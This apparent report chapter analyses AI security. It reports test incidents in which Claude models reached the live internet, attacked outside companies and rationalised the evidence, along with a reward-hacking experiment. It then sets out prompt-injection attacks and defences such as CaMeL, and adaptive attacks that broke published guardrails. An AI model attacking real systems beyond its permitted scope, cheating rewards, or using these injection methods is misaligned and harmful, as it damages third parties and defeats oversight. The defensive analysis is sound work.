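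The models were supposed to have no internet connection, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without one. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the models could reach the internet. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* identifies the partner as Irregular, a cybersecurity lab. According to Irregular's page *Securing AI Model Weights*, its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, which lists incorrect configuration among its 38 routes. A lack of security expertise therefore does not obviously explain the failure.

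Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of their environment. Anthropic says they didn't need to break out, because someone had mistakenly left the connection open. If that is right, the remedy is to have someone check the settings before the test starts, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, rather than to build a stronger sandbox.

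According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. This rate does not measure how likely a model with internet access is to misuse it, because the total does not show how many runs had that access.

Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incident, which dated from April, according to a follow-up letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is plausible, since Anthropic wrote in its August post that for most tests it had run automated reviews afterwards, on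 only a sample of transcripts.

### What Anthropic changed

The August post blames both security and the models. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3 so that one mistake does not expose the weights, and the same reasoning applies to test environments. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models explained away evidence that they had reached real systems, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

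Some of the new controls are ordinary security measures. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, moved its own high-risk tests to more isolated environments, and asked its partners to block internet access by default. Partners should also verify the settings before every evaluation.

Other controls depend on knowing how models behave. A new classifier checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to leave the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners should confirm that each task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), a precaution that a network administrator would have little reason to think of. If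 a statement of fact turns out to be wrong, the model may conclude that the systems it has found are not real.

Some tests need internet access, so testers cannot always close the connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. In such tests, the testers have to recognise when the model leaves its permitted scope and stop it in time.

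Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the July incidents. To investigate, it trained a model on 80 tasks that let models earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside companies and misbehaved more than the released models tested alongside it. The experiment suggests that better training could prevent some incidents. However, another language model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic does not think that cheating in training was the only cause. In a later assessment, Anthropic says that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and that it has added a misconfigured test with no permitted solution.

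Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. This effort began in early April, well before the July disclosure, so it was not a response to the incidents. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

Much of the company's work was ordinary, such as reducing standing access, making internal services verify each other's identity and retiring old infrastructure. Good software engineers can do this kind of work under the direction of a security team, though the post does not say how much security experience the 150 had.

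According to the post, the company overlooked the tests of its models in this large effort, especially those run by third parties. The missing check was simple, so more engineers would not have helped unless it was somebody's job to inspect the partner's settings. The interviews with practitioners showed the same problem on a smaller scale, in companies that left it unclear who should defend a model. It is harder to judge from outside whether the new controls work, but Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

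### The European baseline

Regulators and customers need requirements more general than one company's list of changes. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in April 2025 and made them a full European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promotes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for the whole life of an AI system.

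ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats AI security as part of cybersecurity. It contains 13 principles, each with more detailed provisions. ETSI does not sort the provisions by skill, but most fairly clearly require one kind of skill or the other, as these examples show.

| Area | Ordinary security | Needs machine-learning knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give the system only the permissions it needs (required) | Make the system withstand adversarial attacks (required) |
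| Data | Protect training data from unauthorised access (required) | Consider poisoning when modelling threats (recommended) |
| Suppliers | Check the security of outside providers (required) | Run evaluations again on released models before using them (required) |
| Testing | Assess security before release (required) | Check whether outputs let users reconstruct the model or its training data (recommended) |
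| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do (required) | Watch the model's internal states where this would help (recommended) |

Several of the machine-learning provisions in the ETSI standard are only recommendations, including the use of independent testers with skills relevant to the system. The standard does require systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but it doesn't specify which attacks or how often a system may fail. An auditor can check a log or a list of permissions against the requirements, but can hardly judge whether a system withstands attacks without a threat model. ETSI covers conformance assessment in a separate document.

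The standard is equally unspecific about how well weights must be protected from theft. Where weights could be confidential, developers must put "proportionate" protections in place. A company that could stop only amateurs might consider itself compliant, as might one that could stop organised criminals. A customer would learn more from one of RAND's security levels, provided that somebody had checked that the company met it.

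The July incidents would mostly have fallen under the ordinary duties, such as checking outside providers. None of the 13 principles is specifically about a model that attacks outsiders during a test, which is understandable given that ETSI adopted the document in 2025.

The standard is more demanding about disclosure. It warns that AI systems will remain riskier than other systems even with controls in place. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the companies that operate the system, and those companies must tell their users. A developer that follows this rule would struggle to advertise its defence as a complete fix.

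## Prompt injection: can there be a complete fix?

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older flaw that has a complete fix. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix for language models. He thinks there is a good chance such a fix will never exist.

### How a parameterised query works

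Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. If the website pastes whatever they type directly into an SQL command, a visitor can use the right punctuation to end the surname early and add a command of their own, such as one that lists every customer's orders.

A parameterised query prevents this in four steps:

1. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the surname, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`.
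2. The database reads the command and works out what to do, which is to find every order whose surname matches a value that it will receive later.
3. The website sends the visitor's text separately, as that value.
4. The database compares the text with the surnames in the table.

If a visitor types an SQL command, the database now searches for a customer with that text as a surname. No wording can make the text run as a command, because the database determines what the command is before it receives the visitor's text. The guarantee is narrow, though, because a visitor can still type a neighbour's surname and see the neighbour's orders unless the website also checks who is asking.

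The fix for SQL injection also took years to spread. According to David C, the attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to the safer defaults that have made it rare on websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection as companies add language models to most of their software.

A language model has no separate step that determines which part of its input is the command. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score a CV, then supplies the CV. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so. The developer can put the CV between markers and warn the model not to obey anything inside them, but the model receives the warning, the markers and the CV as one sequence of tokens.

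Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the difference to grammar. SQL has a strict grammar, so software can tell which part of a text is the command. English has nothing comparable, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by other researchers in which neither prompting nor further training reliably taught models to separate instructions from data.

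David C lists three approaches researchers are trying: detecting hostile text, training models to favour the developer's instructions, and marking which text is data. He thinks such techniques can make attacks harder. But he is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. He advises buyers to look for sellers who understand how their product reduces the risk, rather than for products said to "stop" prompt injection.

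His argument is strong for current models, but it doesn't prove that the same will hold for all future ones. His wording also varies, from saying that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" to saying that the risk "can't be mitigated".

### A confusable deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them. Suppose a company's backup program can read every file, and any employee can ask it to copy a file to another folder. An employee with no right to open the payroll file could ask the program to copy it to a folder they can read. The fix is for the program to check the employee's own permissions before copying anything.

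That fix works because the backup program can check who made each request. An email assistant can't reliably distinguish the employee's requests from a stranger's, because both are in the text it reads. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises developers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the model's input can use any tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also recommends detailed logs, since attackers usually need several attempts and their failed tool calls may reveal the attack.

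His claim that experienced web-security staff misread the problem rests on his own conversations, without numbers. It is plausible, because they usually find where data and commands mix and separate them there, and this has worked for decades. Narisetty and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from that history. They compare prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (hostile code in web pages), and argue that engineers contained the older flaws by separating data from commands, not by getting better at recognising hostile input. Since a language model can't enforce that separation itself, the software around it must. If Narisetty and colleagues are right, web-security staff have the right kind of fix in mind and are mistaken only about where to put it.

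### One request through CaMeL

The strongest case for a guarantee is CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's proposal for an assistant with two models, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A planning model takes the user's instructions and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

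Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the newer system handles a user's request, such as finding Bob's address in their last email and sending him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model reads the request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
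2. The interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email. It attaches tags that record where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must reply with an email address. The interpreter tags the reply as coming from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which in this example lets the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the assistant can ask the user to approve it.

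Suppose the last email came from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the entire inbox. The planning model never receives this instruction, and its program has no line that forwards the inbox. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may follow it, but it can only return an address, so the worst it can do is return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

In Willison's 2023 design, the reminder would then have gone to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and added the tags and policies in response. The address is tagged as coming from an untrusted email and isn't on the trusted list, so the interpreter stops the message or asks the user. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each policy as a Python function that receives the tool call, its inputs and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call.

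This design closely resembles a parameterised query, because the interpreter has the complete program before any untrusted text arrives, and the text can only fill in values. It uses methods that computer scientists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s, namely capabilities (unforgeable permissions attached to an object) and rules for tracking the flow of information. It still requires knowledge of language models, for example to judge which tasks a planning model can handle without seeing the data.

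### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the central guarantee control-flow integrity. The planning model writes a program using only the user's request and the trusted tool descriptions, so the program doesn't depend on any untrusted text. An attacker who controls all the untrusted text can change the values the program handles and which "if" branches it follows, but cannot add a tool call that isn't in the program.

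This holds for every possible d, so sending 10,000 hostile emails is no more likely to add a tool call than sending one. A filter doesn't guarantee this. Willison considers a filter that detects 99% of attacks a failure, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

CaMeL also promises to check every tool call against the policies, which restricts what data can go where. This protection is only as good as the policies, and it depends on several assumptions:

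- The request really is the user's own. If the user pastes in hostile text from a website, the planning model reads it as part of the request.
- The tags are correct. A system that wrongly labels an outside document as trusted will treat everything taken from it as safe.
- The interpreter works as designed and the attacker can't alter it.
- Somebody has written sensible policies, and users think before they approve an action.

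*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the CaMeL paper, makes a conditional claim, although its title suggests a complete fix. Its first version, which Willison quotes, says that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved" and explains that users must write and maintain policies and may tire of approval requests. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through himself.

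The guarantee does not cover some harms. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and hostile text in the email makes the quarantined model write that the supplier has new bank details. The assistant has followed its program exactly, but the user may now pay a criminal. Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL team explicitly said that preventing misleading text was not one of its goals.

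Private information can also leak through side channels, meaning aspects of a program's behaviour that an attacker can observe. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a document contains a certain word, an attacker who sees the error learns that the word is there. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL team demonstrated two working side channels against its own system. Garby (2026) notes in *The LLMbda Calculus* that Microsoft's similar system, FIDES, deliberately doesn't track secrets that leak through a program's choice of branch. FIDES also has an option to let simple values such as yes or no pass a policy, because an attacker can do little with them.

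Tasks in which untrusted text determines which actions to take are harder still. A user might tell the assistant to follow the instructions in a client's latest email. The planning model can't write that program without reading the email, which would break the separation. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action, but an attacker can try to mislead the user as well.

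CaMeL checks policies one tool call at a time, so even good policies can miss violations that depend on more than one call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's assistant that must open an incident ticket and either resolve it or pass it on before finishing. No single call can show whether the assistant will do this. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the entire program before it starts and has the planning model repair any program that breaks a rule. It may reject some safe programs because it treats a loop as if it could run any number of times.

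### The tasks that CaMeL loses

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, workplace chat and travel. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) and Narisetty and colleagues both report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

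*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival defence, reports a much greater loss. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, and they had an interest in their own system doing better. Such a test can also easily handicap CaMeL if it doesn't fully describe what each tool returns, because CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results.

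The loss also depends on the task and the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one AI agent delegates to others. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Models that plan better may continue to reduce this loss, though the trend across the five models was not perfectly regular.

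AgentDojo suits CaMeL because the benchmark's tasks are easy to plan, with an average of about five tool calls per program. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model couldn't see the screen, so its programs had to handle every likely pop-up and error message. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence, though some smaller open models performed up to 19% better with it.

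Those extra branches also give attackers more to exploit. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to click through to a hostile website, because the program already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but it has little to check before a click, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The researchers therefore expect defences against branch steering to work only some of the time.

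None of the 629 attacks succeeded, as the guarantee predicts, but they came from a fixed list. Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have mostly tested CaMeL and similar systems this way, even though such tests had earlier made weak filters look strong. They tried an adaptive attack on a related defence called Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions but relies on a language model to write them. Standard attacks on a small open model succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without protection and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack on Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

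This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, suspect that disguising the hostile instruction as routine made the model less likely to follow it, so their adaptive attack may have been a poor one. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attack worked even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the model completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

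### When one agent instructs another

The assumption that the user's request is trustworthy can fail even when the user makes no mistake. Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with a coordinator that instructs the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents and protected each with CaMeL. They asked the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on the chat service Slack.

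The applicant database contained a planted hostile instruction. The database agent and the coordinator both handled it as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The notification agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. Every agent followed its own program, but the system as a whole carried out an instruction that didn't come from the user.

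Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, any such system with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data is vulnerable in this way for some user request. A company could correctly say that every agent in its product runs CaMeL even though the product as a whole lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, is essentially a parameterised query between agents. The coordinator sends its instruction through one channel and any data from tools through another. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

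Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped to create CaMeL, tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% (about nine of 4,745) with CaMeL on each agent separately and none with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no security policies, so they provide little evidence about attacks that only change data. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model.

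### Six restricted designs

Developers can get some of CaMeL's protection from simpler designs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less, and describe six ways to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

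| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the body of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a simple answer | Get one document wrongly counted as an invoice |
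| Dual LLM | The planning model uses the quarantined model's results without reading them | Replace one value, such as an address, with another |
| Code, then execute | The model first writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the search that comes before the reply |

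In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under "plan, then execute", a hostile calendar entry can't change who receives the email or make the assistant do anything else, but it can change the schedule the boss receives. A company might accept that risk for a schedule but not for a payment instruction.

### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that seems to rule out guarantees. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and lead author of its taxonomy of attacks, said there would always be some prompt that could defeat "any defensive infrastructure that you have built around your AI system". Trade coverage was equally sweeping, including Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. If Vassilev's claim is correct, CaMeL's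 interpreter should be breakable too.

Vassilev (2025) presents the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The proof adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

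He begins with a policy and the set of all prompts that it forbids and blocks. The set is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. He also assumes a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement that every program that outputs x is more than n bits long. Roughly, T means that nobody can compress x to n bits.
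2. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, T must be true for infinitely many of them.
3. Imagine a program that searches through every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof of T for some forbidden prompt x, and then outputs x. It consists of a fixed part of c bits and the number n, which takes about log2(n) bits to write down. Even n = 1,000,000 needs only 20 bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
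4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and T would be false. But the checker never accepts a false statement, so the search can't succeed. T is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

This use of Chaitin's argument is legitimate as long as the program can search a list of the prompts the policy forbids. Vassilev then concludes that, for any policy, some hostile prompts will evade it and make the AI system reveal forbidden information.

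### What the proof doesn't cover

The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker can't prove is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail doesn't need to know that to block the prompt. Vassilev also takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks, so the proof never produces a prompt that gets through. Earlier in the paper, he suggests that T could be the statement that x is unacceptable under the policy. A proof about that statement would be more relevant, but the theorem's proof uses the one about compression.

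A system that refuses everything shows the gap. Its policy forbids every prompt, so the set of forbidden prompts is infinite and the theorem applies. For some prompts, no checker can establish compressibility, but the system refuses those too, so no prompt can make it reveal anything.

Such a system is useless, but some useful systems are also counterexamples. A customer-service chatbot that can only choose among 20 prewritten answers will never explain how to make malware, whatever the customer types. The customer might get the wrong answer, which is a much smaller problem. A proof that some prompt always succeeds therefore needs a premise about what the system can output.

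The theoretical result cited in Vassilev's taxonomy covers only behaviours that a model has some probability of showing. The chatbot with 20 answers has zero probability of explaining malware, so the result does not cover that case.

Vassilev also gives a version of his theorem for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. Part of the proof covers the case where every forbidden prompt has a short program that outputs it. T is then false, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't prove T. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove, so T doesn't qualify.

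If prompt length is limited, a guardrail could also in principle contain a list of every forbidden prompt. Nobody could compile that list, because a model with 100,000 different tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Vassilev similarly argues that testing every prompt is impossible. This is a good practical reason not to expect a perfect filter, but the argument is about limited resources and doesn't depend on Gödel's results.

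Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes application and infrastructure controls, such as approval workflows and restrictions on how tools work, but the proof doesn't show that these controls fail. A mail server that accepts only addresses at the company's own domain compares the end of each address with fixed text. It doesn't have to judge any prompt, so a prompt that completely fools the model doesn't change the result. The same is true of CaMeL's interpreter when it refuses to run a tool call that isn't in the program.

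A proof that a successful prompt exists also doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. If each attempt costs a cent and one in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker will spend about $10 on average. If one in a billion succeeds, the average is $10 million. A successful prompt exists in both cases, but a defender would much prefer the second.

Vassilev accepts much of this. He points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and NIST quotes him as saying that the aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, though the theorem doesn't establish the need for it. Limiting the damage relies largely on the outside controls that he seems to dismiss in his broadest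 statements.

### Guarantees about models and about systems

Vassilev's broad claim could still be correct for filters and trained refusals. Adaptive attackers have beaten many of them in tests, and those results support the claim better than the theorem does. Even so, the claim would not undermine CaMeL's guarantee, which is about the whole system rather than the model.

A guarantee about a model would be that its output is harmless for every prompt. Nobody knows how to establish this for a general-purpose language model. A guarantee about a system can be that the surrounding software permits only certain actions, whatever the model outputs. This holds even if an attacker finds a prompt that makes the model produce any output they like. CaMeL provides this kind of protection against whatever its quarantined model returns. It doesn't protect users from mistakes by the planning model, which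 may write a bad program even without an attack.

If the company with the email assistant blocks the assistant's mail to outside addresses on its mail server, it can therefore claim that no hostile email will make the assistant send mail outside the company. This holds only if the server's rule works and the assistant has no other way to send mail out. An ordinary security engineer can check both conditions. The company still couldn't claim that the assistant is immune to prompt injection, because a hostile email might make it send a false payment request to the accounts department, which the rule permits. Someone who knows how models respond to such text would have to estimate how often that happens.

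Software outside the model helps least when the model's output is itself harmful, as with a misleading summary or a jailbreak that produces instructions for malware. There is no tool call to block, and a simple rule can't tell a false summary from a true one. A developer who wants the model to keep answering freely has to rely on training and classifiers, whose reliability can only be judged by testing.

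## Twelve published defences tested again

A test proves little unless the testers try hard to break the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

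Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. One of them, Schulhoff, ran the HackAPrompt contest. Their paper appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference.

### Four kinds of defence

Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model keeps following it. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, searches automatically for wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

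Training defences alter the model itself. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign target prompt injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an omelette recipe. The researchers add a question about the origins of yoga to the data the model reads, then train the model to prefer an answer with the recipe over one about yoga. After many such examples, the model should ignore instructions in the data.

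Filters are separate classifiers that check the text going into or out of the model, and a developer can add one without retraining the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If it doesn't repeat the word, the model is probably following instructions in that text. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise the material. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

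### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access, one for a white-box attacker and two for black-box attackers. One black-box attacker can see the probability the model assigned to each possible output, while the other sees only the final text, as an ordinary customer would.

All their attacks repeat one loop. The attacker proposes some hostile text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The team ran this loop in four ways:

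- Gradient-based attacks work well on images but are unreliable on text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. The team used them only on RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model earns rewards for text that comes closer to succeeding, and training adjusts its weights accordingly.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario.
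- People write and revise attacks by hand.

For the last method, the team held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the assistant's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place. Between them, they beat all 40 challenges.

The team compared the contest participants with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had tried. The participants together succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the participants because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one run at each scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs.

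### The old results and the new ones

The two prompting defences against prompt injection showed the most striking change. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with the fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, but their search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

The detailed results are less uniform. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained against prompt injection. The same model let through 4% of fixed attacks with Sandwiching and 5% with neither defence, so the prompting defences added little even against fixed attacks. The search succeeded 99% of the time against either defence.

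The next table shows how the defences did with two other models. The attack figures come from 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and the last column gives how many harmless tasks the assistant completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
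| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it the assistant completed barely half as many harmless tasks. A filter this strict might stop fewer attacks if its developer loosened it enough for an office to tolerate.

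The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so only the search attack could show whether a defence helped that model. Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences offered no improvement over the undefended model, and this is roughly true of three of the four models they tested. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, or from about 60 of the 80 scenarios to about 38. That difference is probably too large to be chance. The team believes that a bigger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but didn't test this.

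Defences outside the table did no better. Meta-SecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case and RPO in 98% of cases. Data Sentinel had reported missing almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it every time.

These rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team kept each defence's original kind of test. Success against StruQ meant making the model print a set phrase, while success against Circuit Breakers meant getting harmful text. The team also chose the attack it thought most likely to work on each defence. The figures for Protect AI Detector leave out some tasks that the filter had made impossible by deleting information the attacker needed.

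The team skipped CaMeL and similar designs, because its attacks were guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

### What researchers had learned from images

The same thing had already happened in research on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, often too little for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that standard attacks used. An attacker who worked around the disruption could still fool the classifier.

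The following year, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such defences, advised researchers to consider why they were running a test, for instance to stop a real attacker or to measure how far machine perception still falls short of human perception. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues returned to the problem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences from leading conferences in these years. Researchers learned to design attacks around the defence being tested and to give those attacks enough computing power.

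When the field turned to language models, many researchers went back to testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues think language model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier.

This is partly because the new problem is harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers working on images could agree on a narrow task, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. An algorithm could then find strong attacks automatically with little compute. A jailbreak has no such limit, because any text might work, and people can disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may not be testing the same system. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

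Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language-model defence is now more like computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular target. The contest supports this, because people succeeded through creative trial and error in ordinary language. But the team also needed machine-learning specialists to build the automated attacks and recognise when the scores were misleading.

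### How weak defences pass their tests

Developers already know the attacks on a fixed list and may train on them, or on very similar ones, before using them for testing. The model can then learn a pattern in the list instead of the general rule. Chen and colleagues found an example in SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign. Its training examples put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and a model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own. The model resisted every fixed AgentDojo attack but completed only 15.5% of the harmless tasks. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning raised task completion to 84.5%, while 1.9% of attacks succeeded.

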